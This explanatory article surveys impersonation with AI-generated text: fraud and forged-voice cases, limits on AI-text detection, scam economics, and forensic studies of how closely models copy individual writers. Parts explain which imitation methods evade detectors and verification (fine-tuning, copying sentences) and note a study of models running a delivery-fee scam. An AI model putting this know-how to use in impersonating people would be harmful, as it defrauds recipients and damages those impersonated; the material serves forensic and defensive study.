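# Impersonation by AI-Generated Writing: Fraud, Forged Voices and Countermeasures

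## What impersonation by generated text is

Written impersonation is passing off text as the work of a real person who neither wrote nor approved it. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) traces the practice from medieval political forgeries and literary hoaxes to text messages that killers sent while posing as their victims. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write such text fluently, in seconds, and to some degree in the named person's style.

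That definition excludes text the person has approved. An executive who lets an assistant draft her letters, or has a chatbot tidy an email before she sends it, has not been impersonated, even if few of the words are hers.

### A name and a voice

In every written impersonation, the sender claims to be someone else, through a name at the foot of the message, an email address, a phone number or an account. Some senders also imitate the person's voice, meaning the vocabulary, punctuation and turns of phrase that acquaintances would expect. A thief who sends a one-line request from a manager's real mailbox hardly needs to imitate the manager's voice, because the mailbox makes the claim of identity very strong. A newspaper parody of a novelist imitates the novelist's voice without claiming to be the novelist's work.

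Many frauds only require the criminal to claim an identity, not to imitate how a specific person writes. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, gives examples of criminals using AI to pose as bank helpdesk staff or police. The victim has never read anything by that helpdesk employee, so the criminal has no individual style to match. The message only has to read like competent office prose, and a model can help with that whether or not it can imitate anybody. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) had already described this effect on phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to extract money or passwords. It noted that bad spelling and grammar used to give many of these messages away, but a criminal with only basic English could now pose realistically as an organisation or an individual.

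An impersonator's imitation of someone's writing voice matters when the recipient knows how that person writes. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses by email as an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or data, and the recipient may or may not know the supposed sender's writing. A bookkeeper in a firm of ten who reads the director's emails every day might notice an odd one, but a clerk in a firm of ten thousand may never have had a personal email from the chief executive to compare it with.

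### How a language model copies a style

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a stretch of text. It adds one token, then repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those likelihoods, until its predictions fit a large body of existing writing. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of 8 million web pages.

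A language model can imitate a writer's style without being designed to. The most likely continuation of a clipped, lower-case message is more clipped, lower-case text, so a model that predicts well tends to continue in whatever style the text began. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" for this reason.

Imitation by prompting uses that tendency directly. The user puts samples of a person's writing into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers, and asks for something new in the same style. The model's parameters don't change. This takes very little material. Gupta and Ishihara gave their models a single example of each author's writing. More material may not help much. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested up to twenty excerpts per author, performance peaked at five, perhaps because further excerpts added no new information about style or the prompt grew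 too long for the model to use well. If that holds generally, someone with a handful of a colleague's emails already has about as much as prompting can use. Prompting also takes little skill. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested four ways of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the simplest was a one-sentence instruction with a sample attached.

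Author-specific fine-tuning trains the model further on one person's writing, which changes its parameters. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, describe it as the more resource-intensive of the two methods, and Zeng and Nini left it out of their tests because it needs substantial data and resources.

That reasoning looks weak on cost. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of acclaimed authors at a median estimated cost of $81 per author, including the generation of 100,000 words. The real obstacle is getting enough of a person's writing. At the assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the median cost implies a training run of about three million tokens. Zeng and Nini had 2,000 tokens of known writing for each Twitter user in their tests. Anyone can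 buy a novelist's books, but most of what a private person has written is in other people's inboxes. A smaller collection might be enough, since Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relation between the amount of training text and readers' preference for the result. But even their cheapest case implies close to a million tokens, so it is unclear how well a model would do with a few hundred emails.

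### Idiolect, and why it is hard to measure

An idiolect is the set of language habits that marks one person's writing. The forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard argues that every native speaker has one and that it will show in distinctive choices in their texts. An analyst can use a habit only if it recurs. In *Txt 4n6*, a chapter on text messages as evidence, Grant accepts that Coulthard may be right but objects that the habits are not guaranteed to be measurable in every text, however short.

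Grant therefore asks only for consistency within one person's writing and distinctiveness between people. In one of his cases, twenty messages could have come from either of two people, and there were about two hundred known messages from each. One always wrote "dont" and the other always wrote "dnt", which separates them completely. The first also always wrote "just", while the second wrote "jst" about two thirds of the time and "just" the rest, so a "just" in a disputed message points towards the first writer but isn't conclusive. Much of an idiolect consists of proportions like these, and a forger who copies the spellings can still get the proportions wrong.

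### Three meanings of "undetectable"

People who call AI-written impersonation undetectable may mean that the reader suspects nothing, that an AI-text detector (software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text) does not flag it, or that authorship verification accepts it. *Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Roemling and Grieve, 2024) defines verification as determining whether the same individual wrote different texts. In practice, an analyst or a program compares the disputed text with known samples and judges how well the writing habits match.

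An AI-text detector produces a false positive when it flags human writing as AI, and a false negative when it passes AI writing as human. Neither error depends on whether the sender is the person named on the message. If someone forges an email by hand, "human" is the correct result. If an honest sender uses a chatbot to fix her grammar, the detector may correctly flag her message as AI. Verification tests whether the sender is the named person, but does not determine whether an impostor is a machine.

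An invented case shows how the results can diverge. Ruth keeps the books for a small firm, and she receives this email under the name of its director, Martin:

"Ruth, can you get the deposit for the Leeds unit over today? New bank details attached. I'm in meetings until four. Martin"

An impostor had a chatbot write the email in Martin's style. Ruth knows about the Leeds unit and is used to short emails from Martin, so she pays. The firm's detector gives the message a low score, a false negative. After the deposit has gone, an analyst compares the email with two hundred that Martin did write. A careful analyst might decline to give an opinion on twenty-odd words. But if Martin never opens with a name, always writes "til", and gives instructions as statements, not questions, the analyst would have good grounds to say that the email is unlike his. The email would then have passed with the reader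 and the detector but failed verification.

Now suppose Martin did send the message, after asking a chatbot to smooth out his draft. The detector might correctly flag it, and the analyst might correctly find it unlike him, but it would still be a genuine instruction from Martin. Ruth could not tell from either finding whether he wanted the money to go to that account, which she needed to know before she paid.

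Real results differ in the same way. Zeng and Nini found that their prompted imitations did not pass established verification methods. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments in which human readers failed to notice imitations of individual authors, but they describe the evidence on whether imitations can defeat verification methods as contested. Detection also depends on the method of imitation. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a leading detector flagged 97% of the literary passages produced by prompting and 3% of those produced by fine-tuned models. A claim that a text is "undetectable" is therefore incomplete without the test used and the way the text was produced.

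### Impersonation before language models

Jenny Nicholl disappeared in England on 30 June 2005. Messages kept arriving from her phone, and police suspected that her lover, David Hodgson, had sent them. Grant describes how Coulthard compared the disputed messages with known ones from both people and found nine small features that distinguished them. Nicholl wrote "im" and left no space after a "2" that stood for "to", while Hodgson wrote "me" and "meself" for "my" and "myself". Like Nicholl's own texts, the disputed ones were full of abbreviations, but they also contained "i am" and "meself".

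Coulthard concluded that the messages were inconsistent with Nicholl's style and compatible with Hodgson's. Under questioning at the trial, Coulthard stressed that Hodgson was one of a group of possible authors and that the language could not show which of them wrote the messages. Identifying the author required other evidence. A jury convicted Hodgson in February 2008, and an appeal that attacked the linguistic evidence failed.

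Jamie Starbuck made a more deliberate attempt at his victim's voice. He murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends as her. The NZ Herald quoted her sister as saying that for nearly three years the family had believed Debbie was alive and travelling the world. LCCSA's *Killer* (2013), a notice from an association of London defence solicitors, records that he admitted to a killing in 2010 and that the court jailed him for 30 years in May 2013. (Zeng and Nini give 2012 for the murder, which cannot fit both that sentence and almost three years of emails.)

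Debbie used a great many semicolons and Jamie used few. According to Roemling and Grieve, the disputed emails contained far more of them than even Debbie's genuine ones. Jamie had noticed the habit and overdone it, but he had missed how Debbie fitted semicolons into her sentences, and in the disputed emails they followed his own grammatical pattern. Grieve was one of the two analysts on the case. Grant and Grieve (2022) explain in *The Starbuck Case* that they split the work and limited which texts Grieve saw, to reduce the risk that he would find what the police expected him to find.

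In both cases the relatives were the weaker check. Lazbin's *The Impact of Message Length and Medium on Imitation Attack Creation* describes a small experiment from before chatbots that is consistent with this. People were paid to imitate other people's short messages by hand. Ten judges then read four genuine messages by a writer and decided whether a fifth was genuine. They did about as well as chance on texts and tweets and only slightly better on emails. The judges didn't know the writers, though, while a mother or a close colleague has read the person's writing for years. Starbuck's emails are more sobering evidence because they fooled people who knew Debbie well.

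Verification also does not happen by default. In 2007 Grant surveyed the 186 phones that one English police force had seized over three months. The files on twelve of them raised a suspicion that someone other than the owner had sent at least one message, but no one consulted a linguist in any of those cases.

### The warnings of 2019 and 2023

So forgers didn't need a language model, but one might change how much labour forgery takes. Starbuck spent years writing by hand to a few people. OpenAI raised this concern in February 2019, when it argued that technology like GPT-2 was reducing the cost of producing fake content. It listed "Impersonate others online" as one of four malicious uses for the model, alongside misleading news, faked social media posts and phishing. It held back the full model and at first released only a much smaller one. OpenAI was forecasting misuse. At the time, GPT-2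 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and sometimes wrote of fires burning under water.

Europol returned to the subject in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. It warned that models could help criminals write fluent English and also "impersonate the style of speech of specific individuals or groups" to win a victim's trust. The warning came from workshops in which Europol's specialists tried the chatbot on criminal tasks. The workshops are good evidence that ChatGPT would attempt an imitation, but not of how close it came. Three years later, drawing on law enforcement reports from 2025, Europol reported that actual cases of business email compromise and CEO fraud, where the criminal poses as the head of the company, had become more realistic. That realism may come more from fluent, well-informed prose than from imitating a particular person's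 style.

### Three kinds of harm

Fraud is the most familiar harm. The impostor wants one recipient to do one thing, usually to pay, and the deception only has to last until the money has moved. Success therefore depends on the recipient's judgment. Tailoring a fraudulent message to a single recipient is called spear phishing, and it can include imitating someone's voice.

Forging public support requires many comments that seem to come from different people. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay on the GPT-2 decision, listed astroturfing, or creating a false appearance of wide support, among the likely misuses. Astroturfing is not impersonation if the supposed commenters are invented, but it is if the comments carry the names of real citizens who never wrote them. An official who reads such comments has usually never met the people named and doesn't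 know how they write, so the forger needs only their names and enough variety that the comments don't look like copies.

Damage to reputation falls on the person impersonated, whether or not any reader loses money. Gupta and Ishihara describe false news or disinformation written in the apparent style of a target, who then faces public criticism for someone else's words. A good imitation of voice matters more here than in the other two, because the audience may include people who know the target's writing and because readers must still believe the text after the target denies writing it. Verification is also most useful here, since the target is alive to deny the text and can supply as many genuine samples as the analyst wants.

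## Theory: limits on detection and the cost of deceiving many people

A fraudster may need only one email to deceive a bookkeeper, while someone who forges public support needs hundreds of comments. This difference affects detection because the amount of text limits how reliably anyone can tell machine writing from human writing. For the criminal, every extra conversation also used to take up somebody's time.

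### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the probabilities of a machine's messages differ from those of a person's. For any group of possible messages, a machine's message has some probability of falling in the group, and so does a person's. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all groups. It is 0 if the machine produces each message with the same probability as the person, and 1 if no message could come from both.

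Suppose that half of a model's messages thank the reader, that 30% of people's messages do, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is then 0.2. Given one message, a detector can do no better than flag it if it contains thanks. This misses half of the model's messages and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the detector is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the general rule that, for equally common sources, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). Better software can't lower this limit, because the message contains no further information about its source.

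### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned TV into a limit on AUROC, a common measure of a detector's quality. Most detectors give each text a score and flag the texts above some threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect detection earns 1. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve described next.)

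The proof needs only a picture. Whatever the threshold, the flagged texts form a group, so the share of machine texts flagged can exceed the share of human texts flagged by at most TV. Plot the human share along the bottom of a unit square and the machine share up the side. As the threshold moves, the detector traces a curve, and that curve can never rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. AUROC is the area under the curve. The line cuts a triangle off the corner of the square, with two sides of length 1 − TV, which leaves

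AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The AUROC ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 at TV = 0.2, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 at TV = 0.5. For some pairs of sources, no detector can reach the ceiling. In the thank-you example, the best possible AUROC is 0.60.

By the same reasoning, a firm that is willing to wrongly flag 1% of genuine emails can catch at most 21% of machine-written ones when TV is 0.2, and at most 51% when TV is 0.5. To catch 90%, it would need a TV of at least 0.89.

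The theorem holds for any two sources, and Sadasivan and colleagues point out that one could be a single person and the other a model trained to mimic that person. The same limit therefore applies to authorship verification when it has to distinguish Martin, the director in the earlier example, from a model that imitates him. But the TV may be much larger in that case, because a model can write very much like people in general and still not much like Martin. That would fit Zeng and Nini's finding that prompted imitations failed verification.

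Nobody can calculate TV for ordinary prose, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained small networks on an artificial language of three-token sequences, where they could compute TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. In the second, they used real text. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group, and compared the resulting sequences for web pages and for GPT-2's output. The estimated TV fell from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest.

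This is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Replacing words with five labels discards nearly everything that makes up a style. It can hide differences but not create them, so the real TV could be far higher. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict web text, while chatbots get further training that can make their prose less like human writing. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector caught nearly all the prompted passages, which it could not have done at a small TV unless it also flagged most human passages. The detector's failure on fine-tuned models doesn't prove that their TV was small, since a detector can also fail by relying on the wrong features.

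### Many texts from one source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but argue that detection is still possible when TV is small. In their example, an investigator judges many posts from a Twitter account together to decide whether it belongs to a person or a bot. As long as single human and machine posts differ at all in distribution, the TV between a collection of human posts and a collection of machine posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

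A simple counting test shows why. It uses the group of messages whose share differs most between the two sources (in the example, messages that contain thanks). If the group's share of human messages is q, its share of machine messages is q + TV. The tester collects n messages from one unknown source and calculates the share that belongs to the group. If that share is above the halfway point, q + TV/2, the tester classifies the source as a machine, and otherwise as human.

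For this test to go wrong, the observed share must stray from its expected value by at least TV/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes strays by t or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Putting in t = TV/2 gives

probability of each kind of error ≤ exp(−n·TV²/2).

With TV = 0.2 and n = 200, the exponent is −4 and the limit is about 1.8%. In the thank-you example, 200 human messages would contain about 60 with thanks and 200 machine messages about 100, so the investigator sets the threshold at 80. The true error rates are well under 1%. The limit is higher because the inequality also has to cover less favourable cases.

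| TV for one text | Highest possible AUROC, one text | Most machine texts caught at 1% false positives, one text | Texts that guarantee each error is at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 922 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 231 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 37 |

Halving the total variation distance between human and AI writing quadruples the number of texts needed to tell them apart. That could seriously hinder detection if models keep getting closer to human writing, but a campaign that posts thousands of comments can still supply enough texts.

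A single forged email is therefore hard to detect. Ruth, the bookkeeper, has one short message, and at a TV of 0.2 even the best possible detector would be wrong 40% of the time if half of such messages were forged. A longer email may contain more evidence, but *Who Wrote This?* cautions that extra length alone doesn't guarantee that the error falls towards zero. A long deception is easier to detect. Jamie Starbuck sent emails in his wife's name for years, and each one gave the analysts more text to compare. The limit applies only to evidence in the text, so Ruth can still phone Martin to check the message.

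### What the calculation assumes

The counting test treats the n texts as independent. Two hundred comments generated from one set of instructions may repeat the same phrases, and would then provide much less evidence than 200 independent comments. But near-copies under different names suggest a common author, whether or not a machine wrote them.

The investigator also has to know which texts belong together. Posts from one social media account are already grouped, but comments sent to a government agency under 200 real citizens' names are not, so an official who tests all the comments together may be testing a mixture of real and forged ones. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) applies the counting argument while allowing for human-like material in the machine's output. If half of the material is human-like, the effective gap halves,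 and the investigator needs 800 texts to get the guarantee that 200 gave before. Even then, the result applies only to the collection as a whole and can't show which citizen's comment is false.

The counting test also assumes that the investigator knows how often each source produces the messages being counted.

A designer can query a model as often as necessary to learn how it writes, but *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that human writing has no single known distribution. Suppose the investigator sets the threshold at 80 thank-yous in 200 messages, and the messages come from a group of people who thank the reader 45% of the time instead of 30%. The messages will contain about 90 thank-yous, and the test will wrongly classify them as machine-written more than nine times in ten. With one message the false positive rate was 45%, so collecting more text made the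 error more likely.

### Why scammers send implausible messages

How many messages a criminal sends depends partly on what happens after somebody replies. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines why scammers mention Nigeria in emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. The word is so closely associated with this fraud that it warns off many readers, and a scammer could easily name another country.

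Herley argues that the warning helps the scammer. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each reply starts a long correspondence that a person has to conduct. Most people who reply to a plausible message will eventually become suspicious and never pay. These false positives use up the scammer's time.

In the model, a fraction d of the population would eventually pay, and each of them brings a net gain G. Pursuing anyone else loses C, the cost of the effort. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d·G is greater than (1 − d)·C, or equivalently if

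d > C/(G + C).

For a scam to make a profit when 1% of people would pay, the gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted attempt. Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for the Nigerian story, so the scammer would lose money by corresponding with everyone who is mildly curious. An absurd email puts off nearly all of them, and the few who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

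Herley cites a website that catalogues scam emails, where 51% named Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country. These figures establish the pattern, and the model explains it well. But Herley had no accounts from scammers or data on response rates, so more ordinary explanations, such as scammers copying one another's templates, remain possible.

### When conversation is nearly free

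A chatbot that can conduct the correspondence lowers C, the cost of a failed attempt. If a successful fraud gains $20,000 and a failed attempt costs $20, pursuing everybody is profitable when more than about one person in 1,000 is a real prospect. If a chatbot cuts the cost to 20 cents, the threshold falls to about one in 100,000.

Herley also works out whom a scammer should pursue if he can rank people by how promising they look. In one example, the ranking places a real prospect above a hopeless one 90% of the time. When costs are high relative to gains, the scammer profits most by pursuing about 5% of the real prospects and 0.03% of everyone else. With the same ranking, a hundredfold fall in cost raises those shares to about 82% and 18%. Many people who were safe because they weren't worth the trouble would become targets.

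The scammer would also have less reason to put sceptical people off, so the model predicts more plausible opening messages. Readers who learned to recognise fraud by its absurdity would lose that clue. Impersonating a director to a bookkeeper is a different kind of fraud, because the criminal chooses her for her role in paying the bills and does not want to put her off. This fraud requires research and writing, and if these take less effort, smaller firms become worth attacking.

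Fraud has costs besides conversation. Herley notes that thieves can steal passwords by the million but still have to recruit and manage people to move the money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether models will run a marketplace scam built on delivery fees, points out that an AI-run scam still uses tokens in every conversation. A model may also appear to follow the scammer's instructions throughout without taking the buyer's money. Using a cheap model that often fails to collect reduces the scammer's gain as well as the cost.

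If talking to targets became cheaper, one of Herley's proposed defences would weaken. He suggested wasting scammers' time with plausible targets who will never pay, which lowers d. In one of his examples, a tenfold fall in d at very low densities cuts successful attacks 3,500-fold. But the break-even density is roughly C/G, so if C falls a hundredfold, defenders have to push d about a hundred times lower to make the fraud unprofitable. Defenders can also automate. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites Herley's paper alongside existing time-wasting tools, including an "AI-powered grandma".

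By the many-samples argument, a fraud campaign should be easier to detect the more messages it sends, but only for someone who sees the messages together. An email provider might see thousands of them, while each victim sees only the ones addressed to them.

### Writing as a costly signal

The effort a message takes also affects what an honest sender can prove with it. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an action reveals a hidden quality if it is easier or less expensive for people who have the quality than for people who don't. A careful cover letter can show that an applicant is able and interested, because a weak or indifferent applicant wouldn't find it worth the effort. A thousand individually written letters to an official suggest that a thousand people cared enough to write.

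A familiar voice can work as a signal of identity in the same way. Martin sounds like Martin without trying, while an impostor has to study his emails and practise. Starbuck knew his victim's writing well and still failed to imitate her use of semicolons. If a model can produce a passable imitation from a few samples, the difference in effort shrinks, and the voice becomes weaker evidence of who is writing.

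In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to job applications when this kind of cost fell. They used records from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their sample covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, and gave double weight to the criteria for how closely a proposal addressed the particular job.

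Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers with higher scores had spent more time on their applications and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal, so a model had to save them very little work to make tailoring a less reliable signal to employers.

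For jobs posted after 26 March 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85, 42% less than before. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool scored more than twice the earlier average, but among these, the ones that took longer to write tended to score lower. Tailoring no longer predicted how well the job went. Employers gave less weight to differences between proposals, even though scores varied more than before.

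Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and it assumes the signal is lost completely, while the observed loss was partial. Even so, the total benefit to workers and employers in the simulation fell by only about 1%.

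Employers' actual response looks less drastic. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the months around the tool's launch in April 2023 on the same website, but in different job categories. The correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score, based on past jobs, and being contacted rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or wages, though their data end five months after the launch. The shift towards work histories probably favours established workers over newcomers. Workers who tailored their letters without the tool also got less credit for doing so.

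In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) uses a theoretical model to show that able people can sometimes still distinguish themselves when AI makes their signals easier to imitate. But they have to produce something much more impressive, and the extra effort can outweigh what the AI saves. They can also turn to evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. Similarly, someone who needs to prove their identity could use evidence other than prose.

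The comparison with impersonation is limited because the applicants on Freelancer.com used their own names, and employers judged ability, not identity. Employers could also learn from experience. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 proposals per job before ChatGPT and about 17 afterwards, and those who hired someone saw how the work turned out. Cui and colleagues found that employers with recent hiring experience discounted tailoring more. Ruth may never have knowingly seen a forged email from Martin, so she could go on trusting his voice long after it had become easy to copy.

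## Forensic tests of how closely models copy a private person's style

Forensic linguists can measure how easily a model copies a writing style like Martin's. They prompt the model to imitate someone, then run authorship verification on the result as if it were a disputed document. Most prompted imitations have failed these tests. Some have passed, but often for reasons that have little to do with how well they copied the style.

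### From a text to a distance

Coulthard could compare Jenny Nicholl's messages by eye, but a test with thousands of texts needs software. The software first turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers. In a simple system, each number could be how often one writing habit appears. A text with 3 semicolons and 4 dashes per thousand words becomes (3, 4), and a text with 4 semicolons and no dashes becomes (4, 0).

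The software then measures how far apart the two vectors are, usually by cosine distance:

d = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, 3×4 + 4×0 = 12. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, 5×4 = 20. The distance is therefore 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. A text with 4 semicolons and 3 dashes would be only 0.04 from the first text. Cosine distance compares proportions, so a text with 6 semicolons and 8 dashes would be at distance 0 from the first, although it uses both marks twice as often.

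Many current systems use a neural network to produce the numbers. One such network, LUAR, was trained on Reddit posts to give nearby vectors to posts by the same user and distant ones to posts by different users. This works well, but nobody can tell which writing habit a given number represents.

The last step is to choose a threshold. Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR on reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 Amazon customers. Two reviews by the same person were 0.1967 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.3713 apart. The threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair was 0.2648, so the software attributes pairs closer than that to one author and pairs farther apart to two. A random same-author pair was closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time, so any threshold will produce some errors.

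Suppose a disputed review is at distance 0.30 from a customer's known reviews. That is above the threshold of 0.2648, so the software classifies it as someone else's work. It is also slightly nearer to the average for different authors (0.07 away) than to the average for the same author (0.10 away). But some people's own reviews differ from each other by more than the threshold, so 0.30 is far from conclusive. The software would classify a distance of 0.60 the same way, although it would be much stronger evidence of a different author.

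### From a distance to evidence in court

The likelihood ratio (LR) expresses how strong the evidence is. It compares how probable the evidence would be under two competing explanations:

LR = P(evidence, if the named person wrote the text) / P(evidence, if someone else did)

Suppose 2% of same-author pairs and 8% of different-author pairs have a distance close to 0.30. The LR is then 0.25, which means that a distance like this is four times as probable if someone else wrote the review. Analysts often report the logarithm of the LR, which is positive when the evidence favours the named person, negative when it favours someone else, and zero when it favours neither.

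The LR is not the probability that the named person wrote the text. That also depends on everything else the court knows:

odds after the analysis = odds before the analysis × LR

If the other evidence puts the odds that the customer wrote the review at 8 to 1, an LR of 0.25 lowers them to 2 to 1, and she remains the more likely author. Even odds would fall to 1 to 4. The linguist estimates only the LR and leaves the rest to the court. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini et al., 2024) describes this framework as now logically and legally accepted for interpreting forensic evidence.

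According to *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), the numerator of the likelihood ratio (LR) measures similarity and the denominator measures typicality. A close match on a common habit is therefore weak evidence. Suppose Martin writes "til" in 90% of the emails where he could. If comparable office workers do so in 30% of theirs, a "til" in a disputed email gives an LR of 3, compared with 90 if they do so in 1%.

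The "someone else" in this calculation may have studied Martin's emails. A forger who has noticed "til" might also write it 90% of the time, and the LR for Martin against that forger would then be 1. An analyst who compares Martin only with ordinary office workers could therefore overstate the evidence that he wrote a forged email. The size of the error depends on how many of his habits an imitator can reproduce.

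*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes that the leading verification methods produce similarity scores rather than LRs. Analysts must convert these scores into LRs in a separate calibration step, using pairs of texts whose authorship they already know.

### Six models and a hundred reviewers

For their main experiment, Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 reviewers whose reviews were most alike and split six reviews by each into two groups of three. Each prompt contained one group, about 2,100 words, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. The short version of the prompt asked for little more than the same style, while the detailed version listed aspects of style to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences. Six models each responded to both versions for every group, producing 2,400 texts.

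| Source | Accepted as the reviewer's own, short prompt | Accepted, detailed prompt | Sentences copied exactly, short prompt | Sentences copied exactly, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |

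Across both prompts, Gemini's imitations passed 32.5% of the time, and the other models' passed between 0% and 2.5% of the time. Gemini's average distance from the reviewer's own writing was 0.3003, so the review at 0.30 in the earlier example was a typical Gemini imitation. Claude's average was 0.3770, slightly more than the average distance between two strangers, and the remaining four models were further away. By this measure, a random customer's review would usually have matched the reviewer's style better than an imitation by one of those four models.

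The threshold was lenient. Among the 100 people, no two reviews by the same person were more than 0.2648 apart, but each person's six reviews were only 0.13 apart on average. An imitation at a distance of 0.25 would pass, although it would be an unusual review for that person. An analyst with enough of that person's writing could set a stricter threshold, and fewer of Gemini's texts would pass.

Choosing consistent writers probably helped the models too. For five of the six, imitations came closer when the person's own reviews were more alike, with a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. This may be partly because any new text, even a genuine one, will be further on average from reviews that vary a lot. People whose style differed more from other people's were not reliably harder or easier to imitate.

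### Copied sentences

Gemini's success came largely from copying. On average, each of its reviews contained three to four sentences that appeared word for word in the samples. People also repeat themselves, but Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches when they compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three. Telling Gemini not to copy made little difference. Under the detailed prompt, Grok's exact matches fell from 38 to 2 and its pass rate fell from 3% to zero, so copying may have helped Grok too.

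Gupta and Ishihara also looked for sentences that a model had altered slightly. They counted the three-word sequences that two sentences share and divided by the total number of distinct sequences in the pair. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The two sentences share five of ten distinct sequences, for a score of 0.5. The average of each reviewer's highest score was above 0.9 for Gemini, compared with 0.33 for the reviewers' own writing.

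A text may be close to a person's known writing because it matches their style or because it contains their own sentences, and a distance between vectors doesn't distinguish the two. An analyst can check for copying by searching the known writing for sentences from the disputed text, but this only works if the analyst has the samples that the impostor used. Martin's firm would have his sent mail, but a family might not have every message a relative wrote. Copying could still serve an impostor well, since Ruth might find one of Martin's stock sentences reassuring.

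### Emails, text messages and tweets

Product reviews are longer than most forged messages. Zeng and Nini tested imitation on emails by employees of the energy company Enron, on text and chat messages, and on British tweets. For each collection, they picked a text by one author and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of every target. This kept the content the same, so differences in the scores had to come from the writing, but the results for each collection depend on a single source text.

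Their four prompting methods ranged from one sentence of instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. Six verification methods then compared the results with the target's known writing:

- N-gram tracing looks for short sequences that two texts share, in this case nine characters long.
- The Ranking-Based Impostors Method checks whether the disputed text is closer to the named person's writing than to similar texts by other people.
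- LambdaG, which Nini and colleagues developed, compares how probable the text's grammar is for the named person and for other writers.
- AdHominem, LUAR and STAR are neural networks.

For the first three, Zeng and Nini replaced most topic-related words with labels such as "noun", so that a shared subject would not be mistaken for a shared style.

The great majority of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, so the evidence was usually against the person GPT-4o was imitating being the author. AdHominem was the weakest method, with scores close to zero. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. No prompting method did consistently better than the others, and the elaborate procedures had no clear advantage over the single-sentence prompt.

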